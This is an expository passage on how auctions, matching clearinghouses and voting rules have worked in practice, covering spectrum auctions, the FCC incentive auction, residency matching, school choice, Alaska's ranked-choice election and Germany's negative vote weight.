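Describing a prize in a prompt tests how a model responds to a description of incentives, whereas a reward in training changes the model itself. A model in training does not have to understand the rule, but the reward must distinguish good answers from slightly worse ones. The binarized scoring rule does this poorly. When the true probability is 80%, an honest answer wins 84% of the time and an answer of 70% wins 83%. A learner that saw only wins and losses would need about 11,000 trials of each answer before the expected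 difference was twice its standard error.

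## The record of auctions and matching systems in use

Records of a mechanism in use show bids, prices, who got what and whether people kept using the system, but not what an honest report would have been. They can show that a mechanism fell short of its designers' expectations, but the reason is harder to determine because governments and companies rarely randomize rule changes or keep a comparable group under the old rules.

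### New Zealand's second-price sales

New Zealand first sold radio spectrum rights in 1990. According to *Putting Auction Theory to Work* (Milgrom, 2004), the government followed a consulting firm's advice and used second-price sealed-bid auctions for the first four sales. In theory, each bidder only had to work out what a licence was worth and bid that amount. The consultants projected revenue of NZ$250 million, but the government received NZ$36 million. *Selling Spectrum Rights* (McMillan, 1994) reported that one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, while another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000.

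One of the sales covered seven nearly identical national television licences:

| Winner | Lot | Price paid (NZ$ thousands) | Winning bid (NZ$ thousands) | Price as a share of the bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Network TV | 1 | 401 | 2,371 | 17% |
| Sky Network TV | 2 and 3 | 401 each | 2,273 each | 18% |
| Totalisator Agency Board | 6 | 100 | 401 | 25% |
| Sky Network TV | 5 | 401 | 1,121 | 36% |
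| United Christian Broadcast | 7 | 401 | 685 | 59% |
| BCL | 4 | 200 | 255 | 78% |

Altogether the winners paid about a quarter of what they had bid. The Totalisator Agency Board offered NZ$401,000 for each of six licences and won only one. McAfee points out in *Auction Design for the Real World* that the same bid would have won lot 4, where the Board had not bid.

Vickrey's proof covers the sale of a single item, but these licences were substitutes for one another. Suppose two licences are on sale, and a firm values either at 400 but has no use for a second. If the highest rival bid on each is 100 and the firm bids 400 on both, it wins both, pays 200 and gains only 200. If it had bid on just one, it would have gained 300. But if a rival bids 500 on that one, the firm gets nothing, although it could have had the other for 100. The best strategy depends on what rivals do, so no strategy is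 dominant. Milgrom thinks the licences probably went to the wrong firms, though nobody can be certain without knowing how much each bidder valued each licence.

The low revenue is a separate matter, because the theorem does not guarantee the seller a high price. The New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Tendering* (1990) lists sixteen bids for one lot. The highest was NZ$307,700 and the next was NZ$45,000. Half were under NZ$100, and one was zero. When competition is this thin, the second price can be a tiny fraction of the first.

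McAfee's remedy is a reserve price, a minimum that the winner must pay. Klemperer (2002), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, agrees, but adds that even with a reserve, a winner would probably have bid more than it had to pay, so the sale might have made economic sense and still embarrassed the government. The government switched to first-price bids. Milgrom notes that this did not guarantee higher prices but hid the winners' profits from the public. Bidders still had to guess which lots to bid on.

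### The American ascending auctions

The United States used to award spectrum licences through hearings that could take years, and later through lotteries, which speculators entered to resell the licences they won. In 1993 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to hold auctions instead. The FCC adopted a design based on proposals from Milgrom and Robert Wilson and from McAfee. It auctions all the licences at once, in rounds, and bidders see the highest bid on each licence after every round. Bidding stays open on every licence until nobody makes a new bid on any of them. To stop firms from waiting to bid, an activity rule bars a company that has been bidding on ten licences from bidding on eleven late in the auction.

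This design has a weaker guarantee than New Zealand's because honesty is not a dominant strategy. A company that wants several licences can sometimes gain by asking for fewer and ending the auction while prices are low. The theory works best when the licences are substitutes. It predicts that a bidder who loses one licence will switch to a cheaper one like it, so similar licences end up at similar prices. Experimenters at the California Institute of Technology tested the rules on people and checked the software.

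The prediction held up well. In the FCC's first sale, in 1994, ten national licences for services such as paging brought in about $617 million. The five largest, all the same size, sold for exactly $80 million each, and three of the next size sold for between $47.0 million and $47.5 million. In 1981, by contrast, RCA sold seven similar satellite transponders one after another, at prices ranging from $14.4 million down to $10.7 million. In the FCC's next sale, of regional licences, four bidders assembled national coverage on a single frequency. These figures come from McAfee, who helped to design the auction, but they are easy to check. The later sale of mobile phone licences raised over $15 billion, but this is weaker evidence for the design, because valuable licences might have sold for a lot under other rules too.

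The open bidding that brought prices together also let companies send each other messages. In a sale in 1996–97, US West and McLeod were competing for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. US West then outbid McLeod on two Iowa licences it had shown no earlier interest in. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars, but US West bid $313,378 and $62,378, using the last three digits to refer to the Rochester lot. McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester and raised its bids in Iowa, so the threat cost US West nothing.

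Klemperer gives another example from Germany in 1999, where any new bid had to beat the old one by at least 10%. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Raising the lower bid by 10% gives about 20 million. A manager at T-Mobil, Mannesmann's only serious rival, said that T-Mobil had read the bid as an offer. T-Mobil bid 20 million on the first five blocks and did not bid on the others. The auction ended after two rounds, with each company holding half the spectrum at the same low price.

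### Entry and collusion against fine theory

Klemperer concludes that auction design is mostly a matter of attracting enough bidders and stopping them from colluding. He considers most auction theory of secondary importance to a practical designer because it assumes a fixed number of competing bidders. His main evidence is the sale of third-generation mobile phone licences in six European countries in 2000.

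| Country | Revenue per person (euros) |
|---|---|
| Germany and the United Kingdom | over 600 each |
| Italy | 240 |
| Netherlands | 170 |
| Austria | 100 |
| Switzerland | 20 |

Investors grew less enthusiastic about these licences during the year, which could explain part of the gap. It can't easily explain the Dutch result, because that sale took place between the British and German ones. Six companies were bidding for five Dutch licences when Telfort wrote to Versatel, threatening to sue for damages if it kept bidding. Versatel quit, and the government did nothing to enforce its rules.

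In Switzerland, nine companies had planned to bid for four licences. Some weaker companies gave up because they could foresee losing an ascending auction, where the strongest firm can always outbid them, and the government let others form joint bids at the last minute. Only four bidders remained when the auction began, and they paid the reserve price. Bidding up to one's value was still a sound strategy because no company could win more than one licence, but that guarantee covers only how companies bid, not whether they enter the auction.

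When nobody is sure what a licence is worth, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most, which economists call the winner's curse. Weaker bidders have more to fear from it, because they are likely to beat a strong rival only if they greatly overestimate the value. Before the 1995 sale of the Los Angeles mobile licence, the local telephone company hired a prominent auction theorist to explain this to its competitors. The licence sold for $26 per resident. In Chicago, where the local telephone company was not allowed to compete, the price was $31, even though most observers had thought Chicago the less valuable market. Most real auctions involve some shared uncertainty of this kind (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020), but the proof that bidders should bid their own value assumes that they know it.

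Klemperer suggests the Anglo-Dutch auction, in which the price rises until two bidders remain. Each then makes a final sealed offer, and the winner pays its own offer. This design gives up the dominant strategy so that weaker companies have some chance of winning and therefore a reason to take part. Timber sales provide some evidence for this, since sealed-bid sales seem to attract more bidders than ascending ones. But sealed bids also make it more likely that the licence will go to a company other than the one that values it most.

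The designers give theory more credit. Milgrom points out that sales based on theorists' designs had raised over $100 billion by the end of 2001, and that theory had explained broad patterns in bidding for oil and gas. McMillan lists practical questions that theory helped to answer, such as whether to sell the licences together or one at a time. But Milgrom concedes that laboratory tests contradict many of the more detailed theories, that designers also need experiments and judgement, and that the terms of a licence can matter more than the auction rules.

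The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Klemperer explains the Swiss and Los Angeles results with auction theory, and the theory he discounts is the kind that leaves out entry and collusion. The $100 billion does not settle the argument, because nobody knows what the same licences would have fetched under simpler rules. The close prices in the American sales are better evidence for the designers, because their theory predicted such prices and older formats had not produced them.

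### Why hardly anyone uses VCG

The VCG auction has the guarantee New Zealand needed for selling several items. Yet Rothkopf (2007) wrote in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* that he knew of no general VCG auction in real commerce. Facebook has since used one for advertising, but VCG is still unusual. Even the single-item version with sealed bids is rare, as Ron notes, although its ascending equivalent is common.

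Several of Rothkopf's reasons are familiar drawbacks of VCG, including collusion, bids under false names, limited budgets and low revenue. Rothkopf once advised a bidder who valued a licence at $85 million but could raise only $65 million. The bidder stopped at $65 million, and the seller could not know that the bidder valued the licence at more than that.

Other objections concern work that the theorem assumes takes no effort. A bidder may need to value every possible package, and 20 items make 1,048,575 packages. Finding the best combination of bids can also be too hard for a computer. If the auctioneer settles for an approximate answer, honesty may stop being the best strategy, because the proof requires an exact one. Deciding how much to spend on research before bidding can also depend on what rivals are likely to bid.

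The theorem also assumes that each auction takes place in isolation. In one of Rothkopf's examples, a builder needs a ton of sand by Wednesday and values it at $1,000. A seller holds one second-price auction on Monday and another on Tuesday. If she expects to pay $600 on Tuesday, she should bid no more than $600 on Monday, so her best bid on Monday depends on what she expects others to bid on Tuesday.

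In another example, a contractor wins a public project with an honest bid of $100 million when the next bid is $150 million. The government pays the contractor $150 million. If the bids are public, the contractor's bank, suppliers and unions know that it has $50 million to spare and can bargain for a share. The contractor would have done better to bid above its true cost.

Even when every assumption holds, a bidder with a dominant strategy may have other strategies that are just as good for it and much worse for the seller. For example, suppose one bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the other's anything from 5 to 10. When the first bidder's value is below 5, it will lose to an honest opponent, so it does just as well by not bidding, and strictly better if bidding costs even a cent. If it doesn't bid in those cases, the seller's average revenue falls from 4.58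 to 3.33.

These are arguments about what could go wrong, and Rothkopf says their importance depends on the case, but they explain why a seller might prefer rules with a weaker proof. Some governments tried to combine the advantages of both kinds of rules in the combinatorial clock auction, which follows a rising-price stage with a final round of sealed bids on packages. Levin and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, showed that bidders in this format can have reason to ask for too much or too little, or to bid in ways that hurt their rivals.

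### Buying back television channels

The American incentive auction of 2016–17 has the strongest guarantee in this record. The FCC bought channels from television stations and sold the spectrum to mobile phone companies. To buy the channels, it made each station a high offer and then gradually lowered it. A station could refuse at any point and stay on the air. Once the FCC could no longer find a channel for a station, it bought that station's licence at the current offer. Li explains that an owner of one station has an obviously dominant strategy, which is to refuse once the offer falls below what the station is worth.

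This design avoided one of Rothkopf's problems. Deciding whether a set of stations can share the remaining channels without interference is computationally hard, and when the software sometimes ran out of time, the FCC treated the answer as no. Honesty was still the best strategy, because an owner only had to compare the current offer with the station's value. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) found that the clock auction came close to the best possible outcome in simulations, but that weak checking software could make it much more expensive and less efficient.

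The FCC began by trying to clear 126 megahertz and reduced its target until the phone companies offered enough to pay the stations.

| Spectrum to clear | Stations' price | Phone companies' offer |
|---|---|---|
| 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

The final stage left more than $7 billion for the US Treasury. In *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025) call the auction a triumph of market design but show that its guarantee did not cover many of the bidders, because the proof assumes that each bidder has one station to sell. Of the 1,670 stations they studied, 1,368 belonged to owners with more than one. In 124 of 202 local markets, at least one company owned several stations.

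In one example of the problem, there are three stations and room for only one to stay on the air. Firm 1 owns stations worth 100 and 300, firm 2 owns one worth 500, and the offers start at 900.

| | Everyone is honest | Firm 1 withholds the station worth 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Station that stays on the air | Firm 2's, worth 500 | Firm 1's, worth 300 |
| Price for each of the other two | 500 | 900 |
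| Firm 1's gain | 400 + 200 = 600 | 800 |
| Firm 2's gain | 0 | 400 |
| Cost to the government | 1,000 | 1,800 |

If everyone is honest, the offer falls to 500 before firm 2 refuses and takes the only channel. If firm 1 refuses for one station at the start, that station takes the channel, and the government must buy the other two at 900 each. Firm 1 sells one fewer station but still makes more money. The government pays 800 more and closes a station worth 500 to keep one worth 300.

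Doraszelski and colleagues estimated each station's value from industry data and simulated the auction with and without this strategy. Withholding raised the total paid to stations by 42.4% when the target was 126 megahertz and by 13.5% when it was 84. Owners of a single station benefited almost as much as the owners who withheld. In the simulations, a rule restricting which stations owners of multiple stations could withdraw removed 71% to 89% of the increase.

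The behaviour of three private equity firms fits this account. They bought 48 stations before the auction, sold 19 of them to the FCC, mostly at large profits, and soon afterwards sold 26 more to other buyers at a loss. But they may have been left with unwanted stations because the FCC cut its target by a third. They also owned only about 4% of the stations held by multi-station owners. The 13.5% is an estimate of what rational owners could have gained, and nobody has directly observed how much owners did gain. The simulations assumed that every eligible station took part, when fewer than half did, and produced much lower payments than the real auction. Doraszelski and colleagues argue that their assumptions make the estimate too low.

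The failed assumption probably cost the government a good deal of money, but the auction still achieved its main purpose. In New Zealand, a failed assumption left bidders with no sensible way to decide which lots to bid on. How much harm a violated assumption does depends on the mechanism and cannot be determined from the theorem.

### Advertising exchanges

Online exchanges sell advertising space to software bidders while a web page loads. For years most of them used second-price auctions. The guarantee weakened when website owners began offering the same space through several exchanges at once. Suppose the top two bids are 10 and 4 on one exchange and 6 and 5 on another. Each exchange runs its own second-price auction and passes the resulting price to the website, so the first offers 4 and the second offers 5. The website takes the higher offer, and the space goes to the bidder who values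 it at 6 instead of the one who values it at 10. The proof for a single auction does not apply to the combination, even though each auction follows its rules.

In Google's second-price ad auctions, buyers had to trust the exchange to report the second-highest bid honestly. In 2019 Google moved its exchange to first-price auctions, which do not require that trust. It said the change would make sales simpler and more transparent.

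Website owners switched to first-price auctions at different times, which allowed something close to a controlled comparison. Goke, Weintraub and colleagues compared those that had switched with those that had not. Prices jumped by 35% to 75% immediately after a switch. In later switches, the increase faded as bidders learned to lower their bids. An equilibrium analysis would have predicted prices poorly in the first weeks and better after that.

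### Clearinghouses for doctors

By the 1940s, American hospitals were competing for new doctors by hiring medical students as much as two years before graduation. A central clearinghouse stopped this in the early 1950s by matching students to hospitals using rankings that both sides submitted. Roth later showed that the clearinghouse's procedure was equivalent to deferred acceptance with the hospitals proposing, so it produced stable matches.

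British regions had the same problem in the 1960s and set up clearinghouses with different rules, which gave Roth a natural experiment.

| Clearinghouse | Stable? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, from 1969 | yes | stayed in use |
| Cardiff | yes | stayed in use |
| Edinburgh, from 1967 | no | abandoned |
| Birmingham | no | abandoned |
| Newcastle | no | abandoned |
| Sheffield | no | abandoned |
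| Cambridge | no | stayed in use |
| London Hospital | no | stayed in use |

Newcastle's rule shows how an unstable system can collapse. It began by matching students and hospitals that had ranked each other first, so a student and a hospital could guarantee a match by agreeing in advance to give each other their top rank. The clearinghouse then only recorded deals that students and hospitals had already made.

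The theory does not predict that the Cambridge and London Hospital systems would survive. Roth suggested that social pressure held them together, since they were the smallest and the people in them knew each other. His explanation is plausible, but he offered it after seeing the result. The comparison also covers only eight systems. If chance alone had decided which four survived, both stable systems would have been among them about 21% of the time. The case for stability is stronger than this comparison alone suggests, because students and hospitals in the failed systems did make early deals, and Kagel and Roth reproduced the pattern in a laboratory using the Newcastle and Edinburgh rules.

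The American record supports stability more than honesty. For more than four decades, until the late 1990s, the clearinghouse used the version in which hospitals propose, even though honesty is not always a student's best strategy under it. Students today have almost no chance of gaining by lying, and the clearinghouse advises them to rank hospitals honestly, yet Li cites a survey in which 17% said they had not.

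### Schools and universities

In 2005 Boston adopted deferred acceptance for its public schools. Under its old rule, the Boston mechanism, a family that missed out on a popular first choice could find its second choice already filled by children who had ranked it first. Parents who understood the rule avoided listing two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak, Roth and Sönmez found that 19% of the children they studied had listed two such schools, and that about 27% of this group were left unassigned.

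The argument for the change was therefore about fairness, since families who know how to rank strategically lose their advantage if honesty is always best. Rees-Jones and Skowronek point out that this works only if the other families realize they can now be honest. Boston changed the rule for the whole city at once, and nobody knew the families' true preferences under either rule, so the city's records cannot show how much more honest the rankings became.

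Researchers can recognize one kind of misreport without knowing an applicant's full preferences. Some university systems let applicants rank the same course twice, once with a scholarship and once without. Almost everyone should prefer the scholarship version, so an applicant who ranks it lower, or leaves it out, has very probably made a mistake. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found such rankings among applicants for graduate psychology courses in Israel, Shorrer and Sóvágó found them in Hungarian university admissions, and Artemov, Che and He found them in Australia.

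Most of these mistakes did no harm, because the applicant would not have won the scholarship anyway. Meisner and von Wangenheim give the share of them that turned out to be costly:

| Country | Share of obvious misreports that cost the applicant something |
|---|---|
| Israel | 2–8% |
| Australia | 1–20% |
| Hungary | 12–19% |

In Hungary, a costly mistake lost the applicant $3,000 to $3,500 on average. Averaged over all obvious misreports, including harmless ones, the loss was between $347 and $738. In all three countries, misreports were more common among weaker applicants and those facing stiffer competition. These applicants often had little chance of the scholarship, which helps explain why so few of the mistakes were costly. The pattern is consistent with both confusion and loss aversion.

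This method catches only the most blatant misreports. An applicant who leaves out a famous university for fear of rejection looks the same as one who does not want to go there. Meisner and von Wangenheim warn that this can mislead officials who treat rankings as true preferences. If few students from some group apply to elite schools, an official may conclude that they prefer other schools, when they may only have expected to be rejected.

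## The record of voting reforms

Elections with ranked ballots leave a fuller record than most auctions or school-choice systems. Many American election offices publish every ranking, so researchers can recount a race under a different rule, or change a few thousand ballots in the data and see who would have won. Voters may not have ranked the candidates sincerely, and they might have voted differently under another rule. Researchers can still use the ballots to check whether the failures that theorists proved possible have occurred.

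### Alaska and Burlington

In August 2022 Alaska used instant-runoff (ranked-choice) voting to fill its seat in the US House of Representatives. The main candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, give these ballot counts, leaving out write-in candidates:

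| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

Begich had the fewest first choices and was eliminated in third place. After the transfers, Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026. But Begich was the Condorcet winner, meaning he would have beaten either of them head to head. Including the ballots that ranked Palin first and Begich second, 87,859 voters preferred Begich to Peltola and 79,451 preferred Peltola. Against Palin, Begich would have won by 101,217 to 63,618.

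The comparison between Begich and Peltola leaves out the 21,272 voters who ranked only Palin. Begich would have lost his lead only if about 70% of them had preferred Peltola to him, which seems unlikely.

Peltola could also have lost the seat by gaining support. Suppose 6,000 of the people who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second. Palin would have dropped to 52,973 first choices, fewer than Begich, and been eliminated. Most of the transfers would then have gone to Begich, who would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451. Any number of these switches from 5,164 to 8,407 would have made Peltola lose. With fewer, she would still have faced Palin in the final round and won, and with more, she would have had enough votes to beat Begich.

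If 6,000 of the Palin supporters who ranked Begich second and Peltola last had not voted, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have won. By voting, they helped to elect Peltola, the candidate they liked least.

Burlington, Vermont, had a similar election for mayor in 2009. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, report the ballots for the last three candidates. Wright had 3,297 first choices, Kiss 2,982 and Montroll 2,554. Montroll was eliminated, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. Montroll would have beaten Kiss head to head by 4,067 to 3,477, and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. If 750 of Wright's voters had moved Kiss to the top of their ballots, Wright would have finished seven votes behind Montroll and been eliminated, and Montroll would then have beaten Kiss.

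Burlington repealed instant-runoff voting after that election. In both places, the candidate most voters could accept was eliminated before the final round because too few voters ranked that candidate first, as happened to Centre in the earlier 100-voter example.

### How often the paradoxes occur

People discuss these two elections so often because they are unusual. Graham-Squire and McCune collected the ballots from 182 American elections in which nobody won a majority of first choices and searched them for each kind of failure.

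| Failure | Elections |
|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner existed but lost | 2 |
| Removing losing candidates would have changed the winner | 3 |
| More support would have made the winner lose | 3 |
| Less support would have made a loser win | 2 |
| Some voters would have done better by staying at home | 1 |
| Some voters would have done better by ranking a compromise candidate first | 7 |
| The winner finished with less than half of all ballots | 95 |

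Only eight elections had any of these failures, leaving aside the last row. The rate across all ranked-choice elections must be lower, because at least 100 others ended with a first-round majority, which rules these failures out. But the search may have missed some cases, since several of the paradoxes have no simple test. The numbers are also small. Two Condorcet failures in 181 elections (one had no Condorcet winner) are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 4%.

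Later work has changed these findings little. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023), by the same two researchers, puts the American rates at 2.2% for winners whom extra support would have hurt, 1.6% for losers whom lost support would have helped, and 0.5% for voters who would have done better by staying home. Adding one more election to the table gives the same rates. That election may be the 2022 race for a school board seat in Oakland, California, which *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) examines. Resnick, a losing candidate, would have won that race if 40 supporters had moved Resnick from first to second place. In Scotland, where voters elect several councillors at once, the researchers' program found 21 cases of harmful extra support in 1,079 elections, or about 2%.

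One election in the American collection had no Condorcet winner. In Minneapolis's Ward 2 in 2021, voters preferred Arab to Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon to Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah to Arab by 19. McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, calls it the first known American political election of this kind.

These averages may understate the risk where it matters most. Paradoxes are much more likely in close contests between three strong candidates, which are a minority of elections. A state that expects such contests for important offices should assume a rate higher than 1% or 2%.

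### Whether voters can exploit the rules

Every practical voting rule is open to manipulation, so reformers need to know how much a voter could expect to gain by manipulating it. Eggers and Nowacki used 160 election surveys covering about 220,000 voters to compare this gain under instant-runoff voting and plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. They summarize the results in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there*, on The Journal of Politics Blog.

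They calculated how much each voter would gain, on average, by casting the best possible vote instead of a sincere one. They repeated this for different assumptions about how well voters could predict the result and how many others were voting strategically. When voters could predict fairly well and few others were strategic, the average gain from strategic voting was about five times as large under plurality. The gap grew when predictions were worse and strategic voting was more common.

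Instant-runoff voting did not beat plurality on every measure. When predictions were good and everyone else was sincere, a larger share of voters could gain by voting strategically under instant runoff than under plurality, although each gained less. In Alaska, for example, Begich would have won instead of Peltola if as few as 2,582 of the 34,049 Palin supporters who ranked him second had ranked him first.

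Eggers and Nowacki found that these opportunities tend to disappear as more people try to use them. In the 2008 election for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, for example, McCarthy beat Bunney in the final round, but some of Bunney's supporters preferred a third candidate, Goings, to McCarthy. They could have elected Goings if between 14,792 and 26,481 of them had ranked Goings first. If fewer had done so, Goings would still have been eliminated, and if more had, Bunney would have been eliminated and McCarthy would still have won. No voter could have known how many others were planning to switch.

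Alaskans had an unusually good chance to learn from experience, because the same three candidates ran again in November 2022, along with a fourth who got less than 2%. Palin again finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune conclude that few voters had reacted strategically, even though the August election had given them the kind of information a poll provides. Peltola gained enough support to become the Condorcet winner, and none of August's failures recurred.

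However, voters who fail to vote strategically do not necessarily vote honestly. Dellis and Kröger (2024) tested a common argument for instant-runoff voting, that its complexity leaves people no choice but to vote sincerely. In their laboratory experiment, complexity did make strategic voting harder, but voters tended to use a rule of thumb instead of their true rankings. Similarly, people in the earlier experiments on auctions and matching often departed from honesty without gaining anything by it.

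Graham-Squire and McCune think the paradoxes matter little in practice because nobody could plan to exploit them. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) replies that ordinary campaigning could cause them. For example, 6,000 Alaskans may have meant to rank Peltola first and Palin second until Palin's campaign persuaded them to rank only Palin. In that case, Palin's successful campaigning would have made Peltola the winner. This is a fair objection to the rule, since a candidate should not suffer for persuading people. But it does not make the paradoxes any more common, because the counts from the 182 elections already include every ballot pattern that could have arisen this way.

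### Ballots that name one candidate

The most common failure in the record is that ballots drop out of the count because voters rank too few candidates. In Alaska's special election, 30% of voters ranked only one of the three candidates. When Begich was eliminated, 11,290 ballots had no second choice, so Peltola won with 48.4% of all the ballots.

Begich voters who named no second choice outnumbered Peltola's winning margin of 5,240 votes. Palin would have won if three quarters of them had ranked her second and the rest had ranked Peltola second. But among Begich voters who did name a second choice, only 64% chose Palin. If the others had divided the same way, Peltola would still have won.

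In 95 of the 182 elections, the winner likewise finished with less than half of all ballots. In one San Francisco contest in 2010, the winner finished with 24.3%. Winners fall short of half partly because some cities limit how many candidates a voter can rank. Minneapolis allows three, and its 2013 mayoral election had 35 candidates. The winner fell short in 57 of the 72 elections where such limits prevented a complete ranking, and in 38 of the 110 where voters could rank everyone.

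Removing the limits would probably help but not solve the problem, because some people choose to rank only one candidate. They may find ranking tiresome or not care who else wins. If enough voters are indifferent, no rule can produce a majority winner. Graham-Squire and McCune reasonably suggest that advocates stop promising a majority winner.

Approval voting raises the same question, because it works like plurality voting if everyone marks a single candidate. Fargo, North Dakota, adopted it by ballot initiative in 2018 after candidates had won seats on the city commission with small shares of the vote. According to Gall (2025), the city used it in three elections, and winners' support rose from about 17% in 2018 to about 45% in 2024. The two figures measure different things, so the rise doesn't necessarily show an improvement. If 100 people each vote for one of six candidates, the average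 candidate gets 17%. If they each mark two, the average rises to 33% even though nobody has changed their mind about any candidate.

In 2020, St. Louis voters adopted approval voting for city primaries, with the top two candidates advancing to a general election. The general election offers some protection when many people mark only one name in the primary, because voters then choose directly between two candidates.

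Researchers cannot check either city's elections as thoroughly as Alaska's, because a ballot with one mark looks the same whether the voter disliked every other candidate or left off an acceptable second choice to help a favourite. Approval voting has fewer known failures partly because its ballots contain less information.

### Extra votes that cost a German party seats

German voters found a defect that they could use. In elections to the federal parliament, the Bundestag, each person has two votes. The first is for a local candidate and the second is for a party's list in that state. Pehle (2008), in *Die Bundestagswahlen von 2005 und 2009*, explains how the law at the time turned them into seats:

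1. Second votes across the country determined how many seats each party was due.
2. Each party's seats were then shared among its state lists in proportion to their second votes.
3. Local seats that the party had won in a state came out of that state's share.
4. If the party had won more local seats than its share, it kept the extra ones, known as overhang seats.

Suppose a party is due 20 seats in total and competes in two states. It has won 12 local seats in state A and 5 in state B.

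| | Share in A | Seats in A | Share and seats in B | Total seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer second votes in A | 10 | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| More second votes in A | 11 | 12 | 9 | 21 |

The extra votes in A move one seat from B to A. But the party already holds 12 seats in A, so it gains nothing there and loses a seat in B.

Normally nobody knows in advance which votes will have this effect. In 2005, however, a candidate in one Dresden constituency died shortly before the election, so the constituency voted on 2 October, two weeks after the rest of the country, when the other results were already public. The Christian Democrats (CDU) had three overhang seats in Saxony, the state that includes Dresden, and anyone could calculate that about 41,226 second votes in the constituency would lose the party a seat.

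Local newspapers discussed this at length. The liberal FDP, the CDU's preferred partner, urged people to give their first vote to the CDU and their second to the FDP. Landeshauptstadt Dresden's *Bundestagswahl 2005* (2005), the city's official report, separates postal votes, many of which people had sent in earlier, from votes at polling stations:

| Share of second votes | By post | At polling stations |
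|---|---|---|
| CDU, other Dresden constituency, 18 September | 28.4% | 28.1% |
| CDU, delayed constituency, 2 October | 30.5% | 21.9% |
| FDP, other Dresden constituency, 18 September | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| FDP, delayed constituency, 2 October | 10.4% | 19.2% |

The CDU received 38,202 second votes and kept the extra seat. If its share had matched the 28.1% it received across the other constituency, it would have had about 44,000 votes and lost the seat. Strategic voting is the best explanation for the lower share. A difference between postal voters and other voters is unlikely to explain it, because the two groups supported the CDU at nearly the same rate in the other constituency. Unlike voters in Alaska, these voters knew the threshold and had a simple instruction from a party they trusted.

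In July 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the law was unconstitutional. Its *Provisions of the Federal Electoral Act* (2008) summarizes the reasons. A vote must be able to help the party it is cast for, and voters must be able to tell whether they are helping or harming their own side. The court also found that the effect should be expected whenever overhang seats arose. In Hamburg, for instance, the Social Democrats would have won one more seat in 2005 with about 19,500 fewer second votes. The court left the sitting parliament in place and gave it until June 2011 to change the law.

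Pehle recounts that the legal scholar Hans Meyer published an example of the defect in 1994 and presented it to the same court in a case decided in 1997. The CDU would have won two more seats in the 1994 election if it had received 45,000 fewer votes in two eastern states. The judges barely discussed it. By 2008, however, the public had seen a party benefit from receiving fewer votes.

Fixing the rule took several attempts. The campaign group Mehr Demokratie (2011) calculated that, under the replacement law, the CDU would still have gained a seat if 5,000 of its Dresden voters had stayed at home. Democracy International reported that the group and the website wahlrecht.de filed a complaint. The court struck down that law too, in 2012, and parliament passed another in 2013.

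Behnke (2010), in *Negatives Stimmgewicht, Erfolgswert und Überhangmandate*, disputes the court's description of the problem as votes with "negative weight". Behnke argues that nobody can normally identify which voters harmed their party, and that a seat moving between states is an ordinary result of dividing seats in proportion to votes. This is a good argument about the term, but the defect remains. Behnke's own calculations show that the CDU could have gained up to two seats in the 2009 election by losing up to 64,000 votes in the right places.

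The German and Alaskan defects are both failures of monotonicity, but the German one was more serious. It arose regularly from the way the law combined local and proportional seats, while Alaska's required an unusual three-way contest. The German defect also violated a constitutional principle, so the court did not need to show that voters exploited it often.

### Reform, repeal and bans

Alaskans approved their current system of top-four primaries and ranked-choice voting in 2020. An attempt to repeal it failed narrowly in 2024, and another failed in November 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*). The unofficial count on 13 November was 53.52% against repeal and 46.48% in favour (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*).

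That result doesn't clearly show what voters thought of ranking candidates, because the measure would also have repealed rules on disclosing political donations and brought back party primaries in place of an open primary that sends up to four candidates to the general election. The campaign was also unusual, partly because two Senate candidates were named Dan Sullivan. Instant-runoff voting stops similar candidates from splitting the vote only if supporters rank both. It doesn't help a voter who confuses two people with the same name and marks only the wrong one.

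Maine has used ranked-choice voting for state primaries and federal elections since 2018, and various cities use it, including New York for its primaries. But 15 states had banned it by April 2025, according to The Federalist's *North Dakota Becomes 15th State To Prohibit Ranked-Choice Voting In Elections* (2025). North Dakota's law also ended approval voting in Fargo. A previous governor had vetoed a similar bill in 2023, according to American Experiment's *North Dakota set to ban ranked-choice and approval voting*.

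North Dakota banned approval voting for reasons other than Fargo's record with it. The Kiowa County Press reported that the secretary of state supported the ban while acknowledging that approval voting had caused no problems in Fargo. The governor wanted elections across the state to be consistent, efficient and easy to understand. Opponents replied that cities should be free to choose their own rules.

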